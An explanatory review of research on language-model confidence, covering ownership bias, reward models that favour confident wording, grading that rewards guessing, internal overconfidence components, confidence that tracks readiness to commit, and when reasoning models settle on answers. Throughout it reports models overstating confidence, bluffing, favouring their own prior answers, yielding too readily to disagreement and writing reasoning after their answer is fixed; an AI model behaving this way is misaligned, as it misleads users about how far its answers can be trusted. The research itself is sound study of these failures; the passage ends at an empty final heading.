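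Confidence in the four options should add up to 100%, because only one can be right. Depending on how the researchers asked, the total ranged from 198% to 315% when the answers were in the assistant's turn and from 135% to 243% when they were in the user's message. The model gave some wrong answers almost no confidence when they were presented as the user's, but up to 60% when they were presented as its own.

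The bias also appeared outside multiple-choice questions, on mathematics word problems, questions about common misconceptions and a version of MMLU without answer options, with average differences of 7.5 to 20 points. It appeared in GPT-5.2, a closed model, as well, where the differences on ordinary MMLU were 8, 11 and 22 points for the three methods.

Sycophancy, the tendency of models to agree with their users, would produce the opposite result. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues suggest that the model treats the fact that it gave an answer as evidence that the answer is good. In the multiple-choice test, this inference was unsound because the researchers had presented all four options as the model's own answers, including the three wrong ones. It would be reasonable if the model had chosen the answer itself.

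The experiment changes the suspected cause directly, but it also changes other things. When confidence is given as a percentage or label, the question refers to "your answer" in the assistant version and "the answer" in the user version. The assistant version also spreads the exchange over several turns, while the user version puts it all in one message. Varying the wording and the speaker separately would show how much of the difference is due to ownership.

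Whatever the exact cause, a simple remedy may be to show the model its answer as if the user had supplied it, then ask for its confidence. A user can do this by pasting the question and answer into a new chat. As the table shows, this reduced average ECE by 10 points with P(True), 18 with percentages and 26 with labels. The remaining error was lower than the base models' own with labels, close to it with percentages and still about twice as large with P(True).

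However, the remedy often only makes the models less bad. Because one option in four is right, a model that stated 25% for every option would have an ECE of 0 and a Brier score of 0.1875 without distinguishing right options from wrong ones. When the answer was shown as the user's, the average Brier scores were 0.208 for P(True), 0.352 for percentages and 0.181 for labels, so only the labels beat this strategy, and only slightly. The two Qwen models did much better with labels, at about 0.06. The remedy also leaves the model unchanged, so it doesn't help a user who reads the original answer and never asks again.

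### Rewards that favour confident wording

In RLHF, people compare pairs of responses, and developers train a second model, the reward model, to predict which response people will prefer. The chat model then learns to produce responses that the reward model scores highly. If the reward model gives higher scores to responses that sound confident, the chat model will learn to sound confident. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) traces the reward model's preference for confidence to human annotators, who often choose confident, fluent answers over hedged ones.

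Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, tested whether reward models prefer responses that state high confidence. They took pairs of responses from RewardBench, a test set in which one response in each pair is known to be better, and added a line stating confidence on a scale from 0 to 10. When they compared two copies of the same response, one marked between 7 and 10 and the other between 0 and 3, the reward models consistently preferred the confident copy, even when the response was the worse one of its original pair. Since the copies were otherwise identical, the stated confidence must have caused the preference. The reward models also chose the worse response of a pair much more often when it was marked with high confidence and the better one with low confidence.

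Leng and colleagues then trained Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a common reinforcement-learning method. The most useful comparison is between two runs with the same prompts, some of which asked the model to state its confidence. One run used the ordinary reward model, and the other used a corrected version, further trained to score the better response of a pair higher when it stated high confidence and the worse response higher when it stated low confidence.

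The table shows results for Llama 3 8B answering CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge, without reasoning first. The last column estimates average confidence as accuracy plus ECE, as with the earlier SimpleQA results.

| Training | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC | Implied confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Example responses only | 71.8% | 0.208 | 0.59 | 93% |
| PPO, confidence not requested | 76.4% | 0.173 | 0.58 | 94% |
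| PPO, confidence requested, ordinary reward model | 77.5% | 0.222 | 0.51 | 100% |
| PPO, confidence requested, corrected reward model | 77.1% | 0.121 | 0.56 | 89% |
| PPO, confidence requested, adjusted reward | 77.0% | 0.046 | 0.58 | 82% |

With the ordinary reward model, Llama apparently learned to state nearly full confidence in every answer. The same sum is between 99% and 100% on all six question sets, even on mathematics problems where Llama was right only 10% of the time. With the corrected reward model, both Llama and Mistral had a lower ECE on all six sets when they answered directly. This is strong evidence that training with a reward model can cause overconfidence, at least in models of this size.

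The evidence that ordinary RLHF makes models more overconfident is weaker. Leng and colleagues write that plain PPO made calibration worse, but for Llama it lowered expected calibration error (ECE) in nine of twelve comparisons. On CommonsenseQA, implied confidence rose by about one point, while accuracy rose by nearly five. For Mistral's direct answers, ECE rose on five of the six datasets, but never by more than 0.02. The large effect appeared only when training included requests for a confidence score, which ordinary preference data generally lack.

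The adjusted reward in the last row works without retraining the reward model. The program removes the stated confidence $s$ from the response, scores what is left as $\hat{r}$, and compares this with a running average $\bar{r}$ of recent scores:

$$r = \hat{r} + 2(\hat{r} - \bar{r})(s - 0.5)$$

If the answer scores 1 point above average, stating 90% confidence adds 0.8 to the reward and stating 10% subtracts 0.8. For an answer 1 point below average, the signs are reversed. This discourages confidence in poor answers, but it is not a proper scoring rule. The reward is linear in the stated confidence $s$, so the best policy is to state 0% or 100%, depending on whether the answer is likely to score above average. The method also relies on the reward model's score, which may be wrong. With both corrections, AUROC stayed below 0.6 on CommonsenseQA, so they lowered confidence without making it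 much better at distinguishing right answers from wrong ones.

### Grading that favours guessing

Kalai and colleagues make a different argument about incentives. Since most benchmarks score "I don't know" the same as a wrong answer, guessing never lowers a model's score. A model that always guesses will therefore outscore an otherwise identical model that abstains when unsure. Developers who tune their models to do well on these benchmarks will tend to produce models that guess, much as exams that don't penalize wrong answers encourage students to bluff.

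They argue that adding a few tests for hallucination won't help much as long as the main benchmarks reward guessing. They propose putting a confidence threshold in the instructions of existing benchmarks and penalizing wrong answers accordingly. The model can then abstain when its chance of being right is below the threshold, without stating a probability. Examiners could check whether it abstains when it should by comparing its answers at different thresholds. Giving the model a search engine does not remove the incentive to guess, because guessing still scores no worse than abstaining when the search fails.

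Few dispute the mathematics showing that grading rewards guessing, but there is disagreement about how important this incentive is as a cause. Abbott rejects the explanation outright in *"Why language models hallucinate"— according to OpenAI*, a blog post about the company's summary of the work. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* accepts that grading rewards guessing but argues that this amplifies hallucination, some of which would occur anyway because of limits on what models can learn and flaws in the data. That is close to the position of Kalai and colleagues, who also trace many errors to pretraining and blame grading for their persistence.

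A more serious problem is that the argument explains why a model guesses, but not why it states too much confidence in its guesses. A model could answer every question and mark the doubtful answers "10% sure" without lowering its score on an accuracy benchmark. Because such benchmarks don't score stated confidence, they give developers no reason to correct inflated confidence, but they don't cause the inflation either. It must come from something else, such as a biased reward model.

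The incentive also can't explain why models from developers who compete on similar benchmarks differ so much in calibration. ffrench-Constant and colleagues found Claude Opus 4.6 underconfident and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite severely overconfident on the same questions. Post-training can also reduce false statements despite the grading. Kalai and colleagues cite evidence that it reduces conspiracy theories and common misconceptions, and OpenAI claims in its summary of their work that GPT-5 hallucinates significantly less. In a short talk, Kalai and colleagues allow that post-training could in principle eliminate hallucination.

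Researchers could test the argument directly by training copies of one model under different grading rules and comparing how often each copy guesses. Experiments with reinforcement learning that rewards only correctness come closer to such a test, since the reward works in much the same way as the grading in the argument.

### Components inside the model

In *Wired for Overconfidence*, Zhao, He and colleagues (2026) looked for where two small chat models, Qwen2.5 3B and Llama 3.2 3B, store their learned tendency to overstate confidence. Each model answered a factual question and then stated its confidence as a number from 0 to 99.

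The researchers needed a measure of confidence that they could trace back through the network. They used the model's logits, the raw scores from which it computes the probability of each possible next token. Their measure is the average logit for six numbers from 70 to 99 minus the average for six numbers from 0 to 30. When this difference rises, the model leans towards a higher number.

The researchers then took questions that the model had answered wrongly, replaced the wrong answer in the conversation with the right one, and compared the two versions. In some cases, the correct answer made confidence fall sharply. They used these cases to look for the components that had raised confidence in the wrong answer. For every connection in the network, they estimated how much the change in one component's output affected the confidence measure, then summed these estimates for each component.

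The highest-ranked components were mostly in the middle and later layers, the successive stages of the model's processing. They included attention heads, which move information between positions in the text, and multilayer perceptron (MLP) blocks, which transform the information at one position. For each model, at least eight of the top ten components were the same across different sets of questions. A network containing only the 3,000 most important connections, out of more than half a million, reproduced over 70% of the effect. As the researchers kept more connections, this share levelled off above 85%. Removing the top 3,000 connections from the full model reduced the confidence measure by 74% to 79%.

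The researchers then changed the outputs of the top ten components in two ways while the model stated its confidence. Mean ablation replaces each component's output with its average from the conversations containing the substituted answer. Steering subtracts part of the average difference between the two versions and leaves the rest of the output intact. Unlike the search for components, this test used all the questions, including those the model had answered correctly.

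| Model and question set | ECE before | ECE after overwriting | ECE after best steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, PopQA | 0.492 | 0.295 | 0.111 |
| Llama, PopQA | 0.570 | 0.018 | 0.020 |
| Qwen, NQOpen | 0.551 | 0.374 | 0.103 |
| Llama, NQOpen | 0.507 | 0.245 | 0.088 |
| Qwen, MMLU | 0.281 | 0.261 | 0.188 |
| Llama, MMLU | 0.171 | 0.166 | 0.074 |

PopQA and NQOpen contain short factual questions without answer options. Expected calibration error (ECE) fell in every case, and steering produced similar gains in a larger, 7-billion-parameter Qwen model. The steering results somewhat overstate the gains, because the researchers tried several strengths and chose the best one using the same questions. But the improvements are still large enough to show that these components help to produce the inflated confidence scores.

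Lowering ECE may weaken discrimination, which is how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. Zhao and colleagues do not measure discrimination with AUROC, but the Brier score partly depends on it. For Llama on PopQA, overwriting gave an ECE of 0.018 and a Brier score of 0.161, while moderate steering gave a worse ECE, 0.063, but a better Brier score, 0.146. Overwriting therefore probably removed some useful information along with the excess confidence. Platt scaling is an easier way to lower ECE. It uses a sample of graded answers to fit a curve that converts stated confidence into a corrected probability, and it did better in all four settings where the researchers compared it.

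One test examined what the components respond to by replacing Qwen's wrong answers to a selection of PopQA questions. Substituting the right answer lowered the confidence measure by 8.5, a different wrong answer lowered it by 7.7, and an unrelated phrase by 8.7. For example, when asked about Henry Feilden's occupation, the model answered "architect". The substitutes included the correct answer, "politician", another wrong answer, "priest", and an unrelated phrase, "board game". In these cases the components raised confidence in the answer the model had chosen, largely regardless of whether it was true.

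This resembles the ownership bias, but Zhao and colleagues left the substituted answer in the assistant's turn, where it still looked like the model's own, and confidence fell anyway. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues instead kept the answer the same and moved it between speakers. A model may therefore favour both the answer it would have chosen and any answer attributed to it. The PopQA cases can't show how common the first effect is, because the researchers picked them for their large drop in confidence.

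Zhao and colleagues used the same method to find the components involved in recalling the answer, and only about three of the top ten were also among the top ten for confidence. This fits other evidence that models represent accuracy and stated confidence along separate internal directions. But all the models in the study had gone through post-training, so the results can't show whether post-training created the confidence components or strengthened ones the base models already had. Zhao and colleagues suggest repeating the search on versions of a model saved before, during and after post-training.

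## Does stated confidence track correctness or readiness to commit?

Zhao and colleagues found that recalling an answer and stating confidence in it depend on mostly different components, so stated confidence might measure something other than the chance that the answer is right. Kumaran (2026) argues in *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* that stated confidence mostly measures the model's readiness to commit, meaning to give its answer to a user instead of abstaining.

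The experiment adapts a design from animal research. A rodent picks one of two ports according to which odour dominates a mixture, then either waits for a delayed reward or gives up and starts a new trial. Its willingness to wait indicates how confident it is in its choice.

In Kumaran's version, a model first answers a question. In a separate request, it sees the question and its answer again and states how likely the answer is to be right, without being told what comes next. In the second stage, it sees both once more and chooses whether to give the answer to a fictitious user or abstain. The standard prompt urges caution and warns that some questions have no correct option, although every question in at least one of the two sets has one.

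Kumaran tested four models without reasoning traces on multiple-choice versions of SimpleQA (four options) and MMLU-Pro, a harder test with ten options. The models stated their confidence both as one of ten labels, from "No chance" to "Almost certain", and as a number from 0 to 100. Kumaran also recorded the probability of the token for the chosen option and calibrated it by rescaling the option scores with a constant fitted on separate questions.

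A confidence measure can then be tested on two predictions, whether the answer is right and whether the model will abstain. The decision-truth gap is the difference between the two AUROC values:

$$\Delta_{DT} = \text{AUROC}_{\text{abstention}} - \text{AUROC}_{\text{correctness}}$$

For Gemma 3 on SimpleQA, the confidence labels predicted abstention with an AUROC of 0.79 and correctness with an AUROC of 0.56, a gap of 0.23. The abstention AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen answer the model withheld had lower confidence than a randomly chosen answer it gave.

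| Model and question set | Gap, labels | Gap, numbers | Gap, token probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B, SimpleQA | +0.23 | +0.23 | +0.14 |
| Gemma 4 31B, SimpleQA | +0.26 | +0.10 | −0.04 |
| GPT-4o, SimpleQA | +0.12 | +0.24 | +0.10 |
| Qwen 3 235B, SimpleQA | +0.10 | +0.25 | −0.06 |
| Gemma 3 27B, MMLU-Pro | +0.12 | −0.05 | +0.02 |
| Gemma 4 31B, MMLU-Pro | +0.18 | −0.01 | +0.02 |
| GPT-4o, MMLU-Pro | +0.14 | +0.20 | +0.02 |
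| Qwen 3 235B, MMLU-Pro | +0.05 | +0.14 | −0.05 |

The median gap was +0.13 for the stated labels, +0.20 for the stated numbers and +0.018 for the calibrated token probabilities. The figure for the numbers excludes Gemma 4 on MMLU-Pro, which answered "100" in 292 of 296 usable replies and so left almost nothing to analyse. However, the token probabilities also had clear gaps for Gemma 3 and GPT-4o on SimpleQA.

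The prompt's cautious wording doesn't explain the result. When Kumaran removed the warning, GPT-4o's abstention rate on SimpleQA fell from 72% to 35%, but the median gap across the eight pairings was still +0.16 for the labels and +0.01 for the token probabilities.

### A simple threshold also produces a gap

Kumaran acknowledges the objection that a model will also show a decision-truth gap if it honestly estimates its chance of being right and abstains whenever the estimate is too low.

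A model's confidence can predict abstention much better than correctness without being faulty. Suppose a model states 90% confidence in 50 answers, of which 45 are right, and 60% in another 50, of which 30 are right. Its confidence is perfectly calibrated. If it abstains below 75%, it gives the first group and withholds the second, so confidence predicts abstention perfectly and the AUROC is 1. The AUROC for correctness is only 0.70, because some answers at 90% are wrong and many at 60% are right. This gap of 0.30 is larger than any in the table.

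This happens because abstention depends directly on the model's estimate of correctness, while that estimate gives only the probability that an answer is correct. A positive gap therefore can't show that stated confidence contains anything besides the estimate.

### What the residual analysis tests

To address the objection, Kumaran examines the part of stated confidence that token probabilities can't explain. He uses token-probability confidence as a proxy for the model's evidence about the answer because it was the best predictor of correctness in all eight pairings. For each pairing, he fits a straight line that predicts stated confidence from token-probability confidence. The residual is stated confidence minus the line's prediction. If the line predicts a stated confidence of 80% for a token probability of 60%, an answer with that token probability and a stated confidence of 95% has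 a residual of +15 points.

Kumaran compares two accounts of stated confidence. In the first, it is a noisy reading of the evidence, so the residual is only noise and should predict neither correctness nor abstention. In the second, it also contains a separate component for readiness to commit, so the residual should predict abstention but not correctness.

The results fit the second account. With the labels, the residual predicted abstention with a median AUROC of 0.64 but correctness with a median of only 0.49, which is no better than chance. On SimpleQA, the residual kept 90% of the original power to predict abstention for Gemma 4 but only 17% for GPT-4o, so the evidence accounted for most of the link between GPT-4o's labels and its decisions. With GPT-4o's numeric confidence, the residual kept 52%. Also controlling for the difficulty of the SimpleQA questions barely changed the results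 for the labels.

Kumaran also did the reverse, removing from the token probabilities whatever stated confidence could explain. The residual still predicted correctness, with a median AUROC of 0.69, and it predicted abstention about as well as the residual from stated confidence did. The two measures therefore differ mainly in how much information they carry about correctness, and each carries some information about abstention that the other lacks.

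However, this analysis cannot prove on its own that a separate readiness component exists. In Kumaran's first account, the model abstains when its noisy confidence falls below a threshold. The noise therefore affects the decision too, so the residual should predict abstention even without such a component.

Suppose, as an extreme case, that every answer has a 70% chance of being right, but the model estimates 80% for half of them and 60% for the rest, for reasons unrelated to the truth. It states these estimates and abstains below 70%. Its confidence then predicts abstention perfectly but does not predict correctness at all. Removing the real evidence changes nothing, because it is the same for every answer. The residual shows the pattern that Kumaran attributes to readiness to commit, even though the model is only reporting a mistaken estimate of its chance of being right.

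In several pairings the residual's AUROC for correctness was below 0.5, so extra confidence went slightly more often with wrong answers than with right ones. Kumaran takes this as strong evidence against the first account. It does count against the idea that stated confidence contains evidence about the truth that the token probabilities miss, but a mistaken belief could also produce an AUROC below 0.5.

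The analysis rules out the possibility that the errors in stated confidence arise only when the model puts its confidence into words, since such errors wouldn't affect a decision made in a separate request. The errors and the decisions have a common source, but it remains unclear whether that source is better described as readiness to commit or as a poor estimate of correctness.

One test would be to tell the model, before it states its confidence, that a wrong answer will have serious consequences. This should make the model less ready to commit without changing its estimate of being right, so if its stated confidence falls, that confidence probably tracks readiness to commit. Kumaran's comparison of the two prompts can't answer the question, because the models stated their confidence before they saw either prompt.

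### Reasoning models

Kumaran repeated the experiment with Gemini 3 Flash, Kimi K2 Think, GPT-oss-120B and Qwen 3 235B in its reasoning mode. He added harder questions from the hard tier of SuperGPQA, which covers graduate-level subjects, and from Humanity's Last Exam (HLE), the only set with free-form answers. The models used labels only, and they saw their own reasoning traces again both when stating their confidence and when deciding whether to abstain.

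Stated confidence predicted abstention better than correctness in 15 of 16 pairings of model and benchmark, with a median AUROC difference of 0.16. The exception was Kimi K2 Think on HLE, where nearly all the confidence values were at the top of the scale. For GPT-oss-120B on MMLU-Pro, stated confidence predicted correctness fairly well (AUROC 0.77) and abstention almost perfectly (0.96). In 13 of the 16 pairings, stated confidence also varied more with whether the model later abstained than with whether the answer was right.

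The residual analysis is weaker here because token probabilities late in a reasoning trace measure the model's evidence poorly. Kumaran could obtain usable probabilities in only seven pairings, and in four of those stated confidence predicted correctness better than they did. After he controlled for correctness and token probabilities, stated confidence kept a median of 87% of its power to predict abstention, but these controls may not account for much of the evidence.

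The reasoning traces may also contribute to the gap. A convincing trace for a wrong answer could raise the model's confidence and make it less likely to abstain. Repeating both requests without the traces would show how much they contribute.

### Evidence from inside two Gemma models

If confidence and abstention have a common source, it might be visible inside the model before anyone mentions abstaining. Kumaran looked for it by recording Gemma 4 31B's activations, the numbers that pass between its layers, at the token just after its answer to each SimpleQA question. He then trained linear probes, which are simple classifiers, to predict from these activations whether the answer was right and whether the model would later abstain.

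The best probe for abstention had an AUROC of 0.94, while the probe for correctness levelled off at about 0.66. All three confidence measures combined predicted abstention with an AUROC of about 0.82, so the activations contained information about the decision that the measures missed. The two probes used almost perpendicular directions in the activations, so moving along one barely changes the other. Along the abstention direction, the answers formed two distinct clusters. The smaller one contained 15.7% of the answers, close to the model's abstention rate of 15.3%. Gemma 3 27B gave similar results, with AUROCs of 0.95 for abstention and 0.64 for correctness.

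Some of this difference is unsurprising. These models chose tokens without randomness, so their decision to abstain depends only on how they process the text. Correctness also depends on facts the model may not know, so no probe could predict it perfectly from the activations.

Kumaran argues that the abstention signal arises largely after the model has answered, because the probe's AUROC was only 0.68 at the end of the question. But the model had not yet read the answer options at that point, so the signal could instead come from reading them. A probe placed between the options and the answer would separate the two explanations.

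To test whether these activations affect the decision, Kumaran changed them directly in Gemma 4. He found a direction for stated confidence by taking the average difference between activations for answers with high and low stated confidence, then removed the part it shared with the equivalent direction for token probabilities. He added the remainder to the model's activations, or subtracted it, as the model made its decision. Pushing towards low confidence made Gemma 4 abstain more often on 200 questions that he had not used to find the direction. Pushing towards high confidence reduced abstention by less, perhaps because the model rarely abstained to begin with.

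This is good evidence that something specific to stated confidence can influence the decision. It comes from only one model, because the two directions were too similar to separate in Gemma 3. It also doesn't settle whether stated confidence reflects a model's belief that it is right or its readiness to commit, because changing either should affect abstention in the same way.

### How a model treats its own first answer

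Both of Kumaran's requests show the model its answer, labelled as its own. Earlier work suggests that this matters. In *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change*, Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025) asked models which of two latitudes belonged to a city, then gave them a chance to change their answer. They either showed the model its first answer or replaced it with "xx". They also varied the advice from a second, fictitious model, which agreed, disagreed or gave no answer, and had a stated accuracy between 50% and 100%. They measured confidence as calibrated token probability, so the results may not fully apply to stated confidence.

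Gemma 3 12B changed its answer 32.5% of the time when its first answer was hidden and 13.1% of the time when it was visible. The model never changed a visible answer when it received no advice. Showing the model its first answer raised its confidence in that answer by 21 points on average, although this added no new information.

The researchers tested several explanations for the effect. Blind copying was not the cause, since the model corrected its answer most of the time when they swapped in the wrong one on a task of picking the even number. The effect also persisted when the prompt contained all the relevant facts, with made-up cities. But it disappeared when they attributed the first answer to another model, and the change rates were then 31.3% with the answer hidden and 33.2% with it visible. This agrees with the ownership bias that Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues found in stated confidence.

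The same models gave too much weight to disagreement. Suppose a model is 80% confident and an adviser with 70% accuracy picks the other option. By Bayes' rule, its confidence should fall to

$$\frac{0.8 \times 0.3}{0.8 \times 0.3 + 0.2 \times 0.7} \approx 0.63$$

When Gemma's first answer was hidden, opposing advice moved its confidence an average of 2.58 times as far as the rule allows. A shift that large would lower its confidence from 80% to about 37%, and Gemma would switch answers. Even when the adviser's accuracy was 50%, which is chance on a two-option question, opposing advice made Gemma switch more often than not unless its initial confidence was above about 77%. Advice that agreed with Gemma had roughly the right effect.

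GPT-4o behaved similarly in most respects, but disagreement affected it more. It changed its answer 84% of the time when the adviser disagreed, even though it could see its own first answer. The researchers suggest that training on human preferences may make models too deferential, but they didn't test models without that training.

A model's bias toward its own answers might also help explain why its stated confidence tracks readiness to commit more closely than correctness. If the bias is stronger for some answers than others, it would raise both confidence and readiness to commit on those answers without making them more likely to be right. Repeating Kumaran's two-stage experiment with the answers attributed to another model could test this.

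### Deciding when to trust an answer

Whether the extra component is readiness to commit or mistaken belief matters less to a user, because in either case high stated confidence is better evidence that the model will commit to its answer than that the answer is correct. If a model states 95% confidence and also chooses to answer, the choice adds little reassurance, because it probably has the same source as the stated confidence.

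We can use Kumaran's abstention rates to calculate how much a user would gain by accepting only the answers a model gives when it can abstain.

| Model and question set | Answers withheld | Accuracy, all answers | Accuracy, given | Accuracy, withheld |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, SimpleQA | 72% | 64% | 80% | 57% |
| Gemma 4 31B, SimpleQA | 15% | 58% | 59% | 53% |
| Qwen 3 235B without reasoning, MMLU-Pro | 31% | 43% | 51% | 25% |
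| GPT-oss-120B, MMLU-Pro | 7% | 86% | 89% | 41% |
| GPT-oss-120B, HLE | 46% | 7% | 8% | 6% |

Choosing when to abstain raised the accuracy of the answers GPT-4o gave by 16 points, but it withheld most of its right answers. Gemma 4's choices about when to abstain barely helped on SimpleQA. On HLE, GPT-oss-120B withheld nearly half its answers, and 92% of those it gave were still wrong. These figures come from particular prompts with no real consequences, so a deployed model might abstain more or less often.

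In Carnegie Mellon University's *AI Chatbots Remain Overconfident*, the researcher Cash suggests that users ask chatbots how confident they are and treat low confidence as a sign that an answer can't be trusted. Low confidence is a reasonable prompt to check an answer, but a cautious response is weak evidence of an error, because 57% of the answers that GPT-4o withheld were right. An important answer is worth checking even when the chatbot is highly confident.

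Before automatically accepting answers above some confidence level, users should grade a sample from the same task and measure how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. For short multiple-choice answers without reasoning, token probabilities are a better choice than confidence labels where the developer provides them. In Kumaran's tests, their AUROC for correctness was 0.62 to 0.80, compared with 0.53 to 0.65 for the labels. Reasoning models do not yet have an equally good alternative.

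The 2025 results also suggest taking care when asking for a second opinion, because a model tends to keep its first answer when it can see it and may abandon a right answer too easily when the prompt expresses disagreement. Asking the question again in a new conversation, without the first answer or any hint of doubt, avoids both problems.

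## When does a model settle on its answer?

In Kumaran's work, readiness to commit concerns whether a model answers at all. Researchers also use "commitment" to mean the point in a reasoning trace after which the model's preferred answer no longer changes. Their estimates of this point range from before the first word of reasoning to near the last. Much of the disagreement seems to come from differences in their tasks and in how they define a settled answer.

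### Forcing an answer partway through

A finished reasoning trace doesn't show when the model settled on its answer, because the model may keep writing steps and checks after its preferred answer has stopped changing. Researchers usually find this out by interrupting the reasoning. Datta, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Decide Early and Explain Later*, let a model write a full trace and then cut it after each sentence. At each cut, they insert the marker that ends the reasoning and then the opening words of an answer, so the model has to answer from the reasoning up to that point. They also force an answer before any reasoning.

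Suppose a model writes eight sentences of reasoning about a question with options A to D, and its forced answers are:

| Sentences of reasoning so far | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forced answer | B | B | C | B | D | D | D | D | D |

The model's answer changes three times, the last time at the fourth sentence. That sentence is therefore the point of commitment, and half the trace comes after it.

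Under this definition, a brief change of answer can move the commitment point later. If the model had answered A after sentence 7 and then returned to D, commitment would move to sentence 8, even though D had been the answer for most of the second half. Datta and colleagues found about three to five such flips per trace on numeric problems with their Qwen models, so they also report a smoothed version, which accepts a new answer only after it has lasted several cuts in a row. A three-cut rule would ignore the single A and place commitment at sentence 6, where D appears for the third time.

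The table shows their results for Qwen3 4B, a small open reasoning model.

| Task | Answer never changes | Never changes, smoothed | Average changes | Share of trace after last change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing a software tool | 98% | 99% | 0.2 | 41% |
| Multiple choice, four options | 59% | 67% | 3.6 | 36% |
| Writing a search query | 54% | 63% | 0.9 | 65% |
| Mathematics, numeric answer | 19% | 24% | 7.2 | 43% |

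(The last column apparently leaves out traces whose answer never changed. All of such a trace comes after commitment, so the figure for tool choice would otherwise be close to 100%.)

Across these results, Datta and colleagues report that the answer changes in only 32% of queries and that the model writes an average of 760 more tokens after the last change. Both figures appear to come from the smoothed sequences. Without smoothing, the answer changed on about 37% of the questions, and the average across the four tasks was about 550 tokens after the last change. The mix of tasks affects these figures more than the smoothing does. The paper's title fits tool choice very well and multiple choice fairly well, but on the mathematics problems the answer changed at least once in four out of five traces.

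The researchers also tested three harder sets, and the share of the trace that came after the last change of answer was 50% on Humanity's Last Exam, 46% on GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science questions) and 16% on problems from the 2026 AIME mathematics competition. Settling early did not indicate that an answer was right. On Humanity's Last Exam, the answer never changed on 39% of questions, but accuracy was only 5%, so the model began with a wrong answer and kept it on at least a third of all questions.

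### Measuring preference over a fixed set of answers

A forced answer shows which option is ahead but not by how much. A model that slightly prefers B every time it is forced to answer looks as settled as one that is sure of B. *When Does a Language Model Commit?* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) avoids this problem by fixing the possible answers in advance and measuring the probability of each one at every token.

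For a yes-or-no question, they calculate the probability that the model would continue with each answer, adding together the different wordings they count as the same answer, and take the difference of the logarithms:

$$\delta = \log P(\text{yes}) - \log P(\text{no})$$

In the middle of a calculation, "yes" and "no" may both have tiny probabilities, because the model is far more likely to write the next step than a verdict. $\delta$ depends only on their ratio. If "yes" has a probability of 2% and "no" 0.2%, then $\delta$ is about 2.3, and "yes" has 91% of their combined probability.

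Commitment is the first token at which the eventual answer is ahead by at least 2 in log-odds (88% against 12%) and after which it stays ahead until it appears in the text. The lead is the number of tokens between commitment and the written answer.

Zhang and colleagues had the model always pick the most probable token, so the simpler check of letting it continue from each point would not show when it settled on its answer. Every restart would reproduce the same text and the same answer, so every trace would look committed from the first token.

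One study tested Qwen3 4B Instruct on small arithmetic questions. The model had to answer in a fixed five-line layout: two partial sums, a total, whether the total was even or odd, and a verdict. Three variants changed the wording of the prompt, the words for the verdict, or the question itself.

| Version | Traces | Verdict appears at token | Lead | Lead with a threshold of 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
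| Is a+b+c+d even? | 96 | 43.1 | 17.4 | 13.7 |
| Same question, different layout wording | 96 | 53.8 | 19.7 | 15.3 |
| Same question, "affirmative" or "negative" | 96 | 41.3 | 17.2 | 16.2 |
| Is a+b greater than c+d? | 64 | 36.6 | 31.1 | 20.8 |

The lead remains even when the threshold is 8, which requires the eventual answer to have more than 99.9% of the shared probability. On the even-or-odd question, however, the answer format inflates the lead, because the line before the verdict already reveals the answer with the word "even" or "odd", but the lead is measured up to the verdict itself. The median lead in the standard version was 10 tokens, roughly the length of those last two lines, so in many traces the model may have settled on the verdict only once it had the total.

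On the comparison question, by contrast, the model committed after about five tokens on average, before it could have written much of the working. It was right 84% of the time, and it had also committed to eight of its ten wrong verdicts before giving them, by an average of 19 tokens. The method therefore measures which answer the model will give, whether or not that answer is true.

### Halfway, near the end or before the start

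Other studies that force answers find commitment at quite different points. In *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents*, Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026) had gpt-oss-20b, an open OpenAI model, move through a small maze drawn in text to collect a key, open a door and reach a goal. At each step, the model reasoned and then chose one of four directions. For 1,276 of these decisions, the researchers cut the reasoning at about 77 points each and recorded which direction the model preferred at each point.

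The median commitment came 49% of the way through the trace. Before committing, the model changed its preferred direction six times on average. The average probability of the direction it finally chose rose from 35% in the first tenth of the trace to 92% in the last quarter, and the chance of a change at the next cut fell from 13% to 2%. The commitment point is therefore a convenient marker within a gradual change, and a few stray changes of direction could move it a long way.

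In 752 of the 753 decisions where the written reasoning contained an identifiable statement of the choice, the forced preference had settled before that statement, by a median of 523 tokens. Dating the decision from the statement would therefore usually place it too late.

In Dalton's *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026), the models settled on their answers much later. Dalton tested three versions of Olmo 3 7B Instruct, saved after successive stages of post-training, on adding two four-digit or six-digit numbers. Each version wrote out its working for the same 77 sums. Dalton then cut these traces between steps and gave each partial trace to all three versions, which had to answer immediately.

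By halfway through, at most 18.8% of the traces had reached commitment, whichever version wrote the trace and whichever read it. By 80% of the way through, the highest figure was 44.4%. At the end, the figures ranged from 40.0% to 84.4%.

The models could often give the right sum before writing any working. Their accuracy then fell sharply after the first few steps, stayed low or unstable through much of the trace and recovered near the end. Dalton warns against concluding from this drop that the models had lost the answer, because a model asked for the total just after writing "tens: 7 + 8 = 15" may well give a number from the working instead.

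At the other extreme, Sarfati, Tiwari and colleagues (2026) report in *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* that forecasts are largely fixed before reasoning begins. They studied models trained to predict real events, such as the outcome of a political or sporting contest, from news articles supplied in the prompt. Much of their work uses probes to estimate whether a forecast is right, but they tested timing by making a 32-billion-parameter forecasting model answer without reasoning and comparing that answer with the forecast it normally gave after reasoning.

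They conclude that the answer is mostly set in advance and that reasoning improves accuracy only slightly. When they used the spread of the model's answers before reasoning to decide which questions needed a full trace, they cut the number of generated tokens by 30% to 47% without losing accuracy. However, they compare only the answers before and after the trace, so a model that starts with one answer, moves to another and comes back would count as a match, while Datta and colleagues would record two changes. Sarfati and colleagues found that the model's confidence hardly depended on the reasoning, so it seems to have been more firmly set than the answer.

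### Why the results differ

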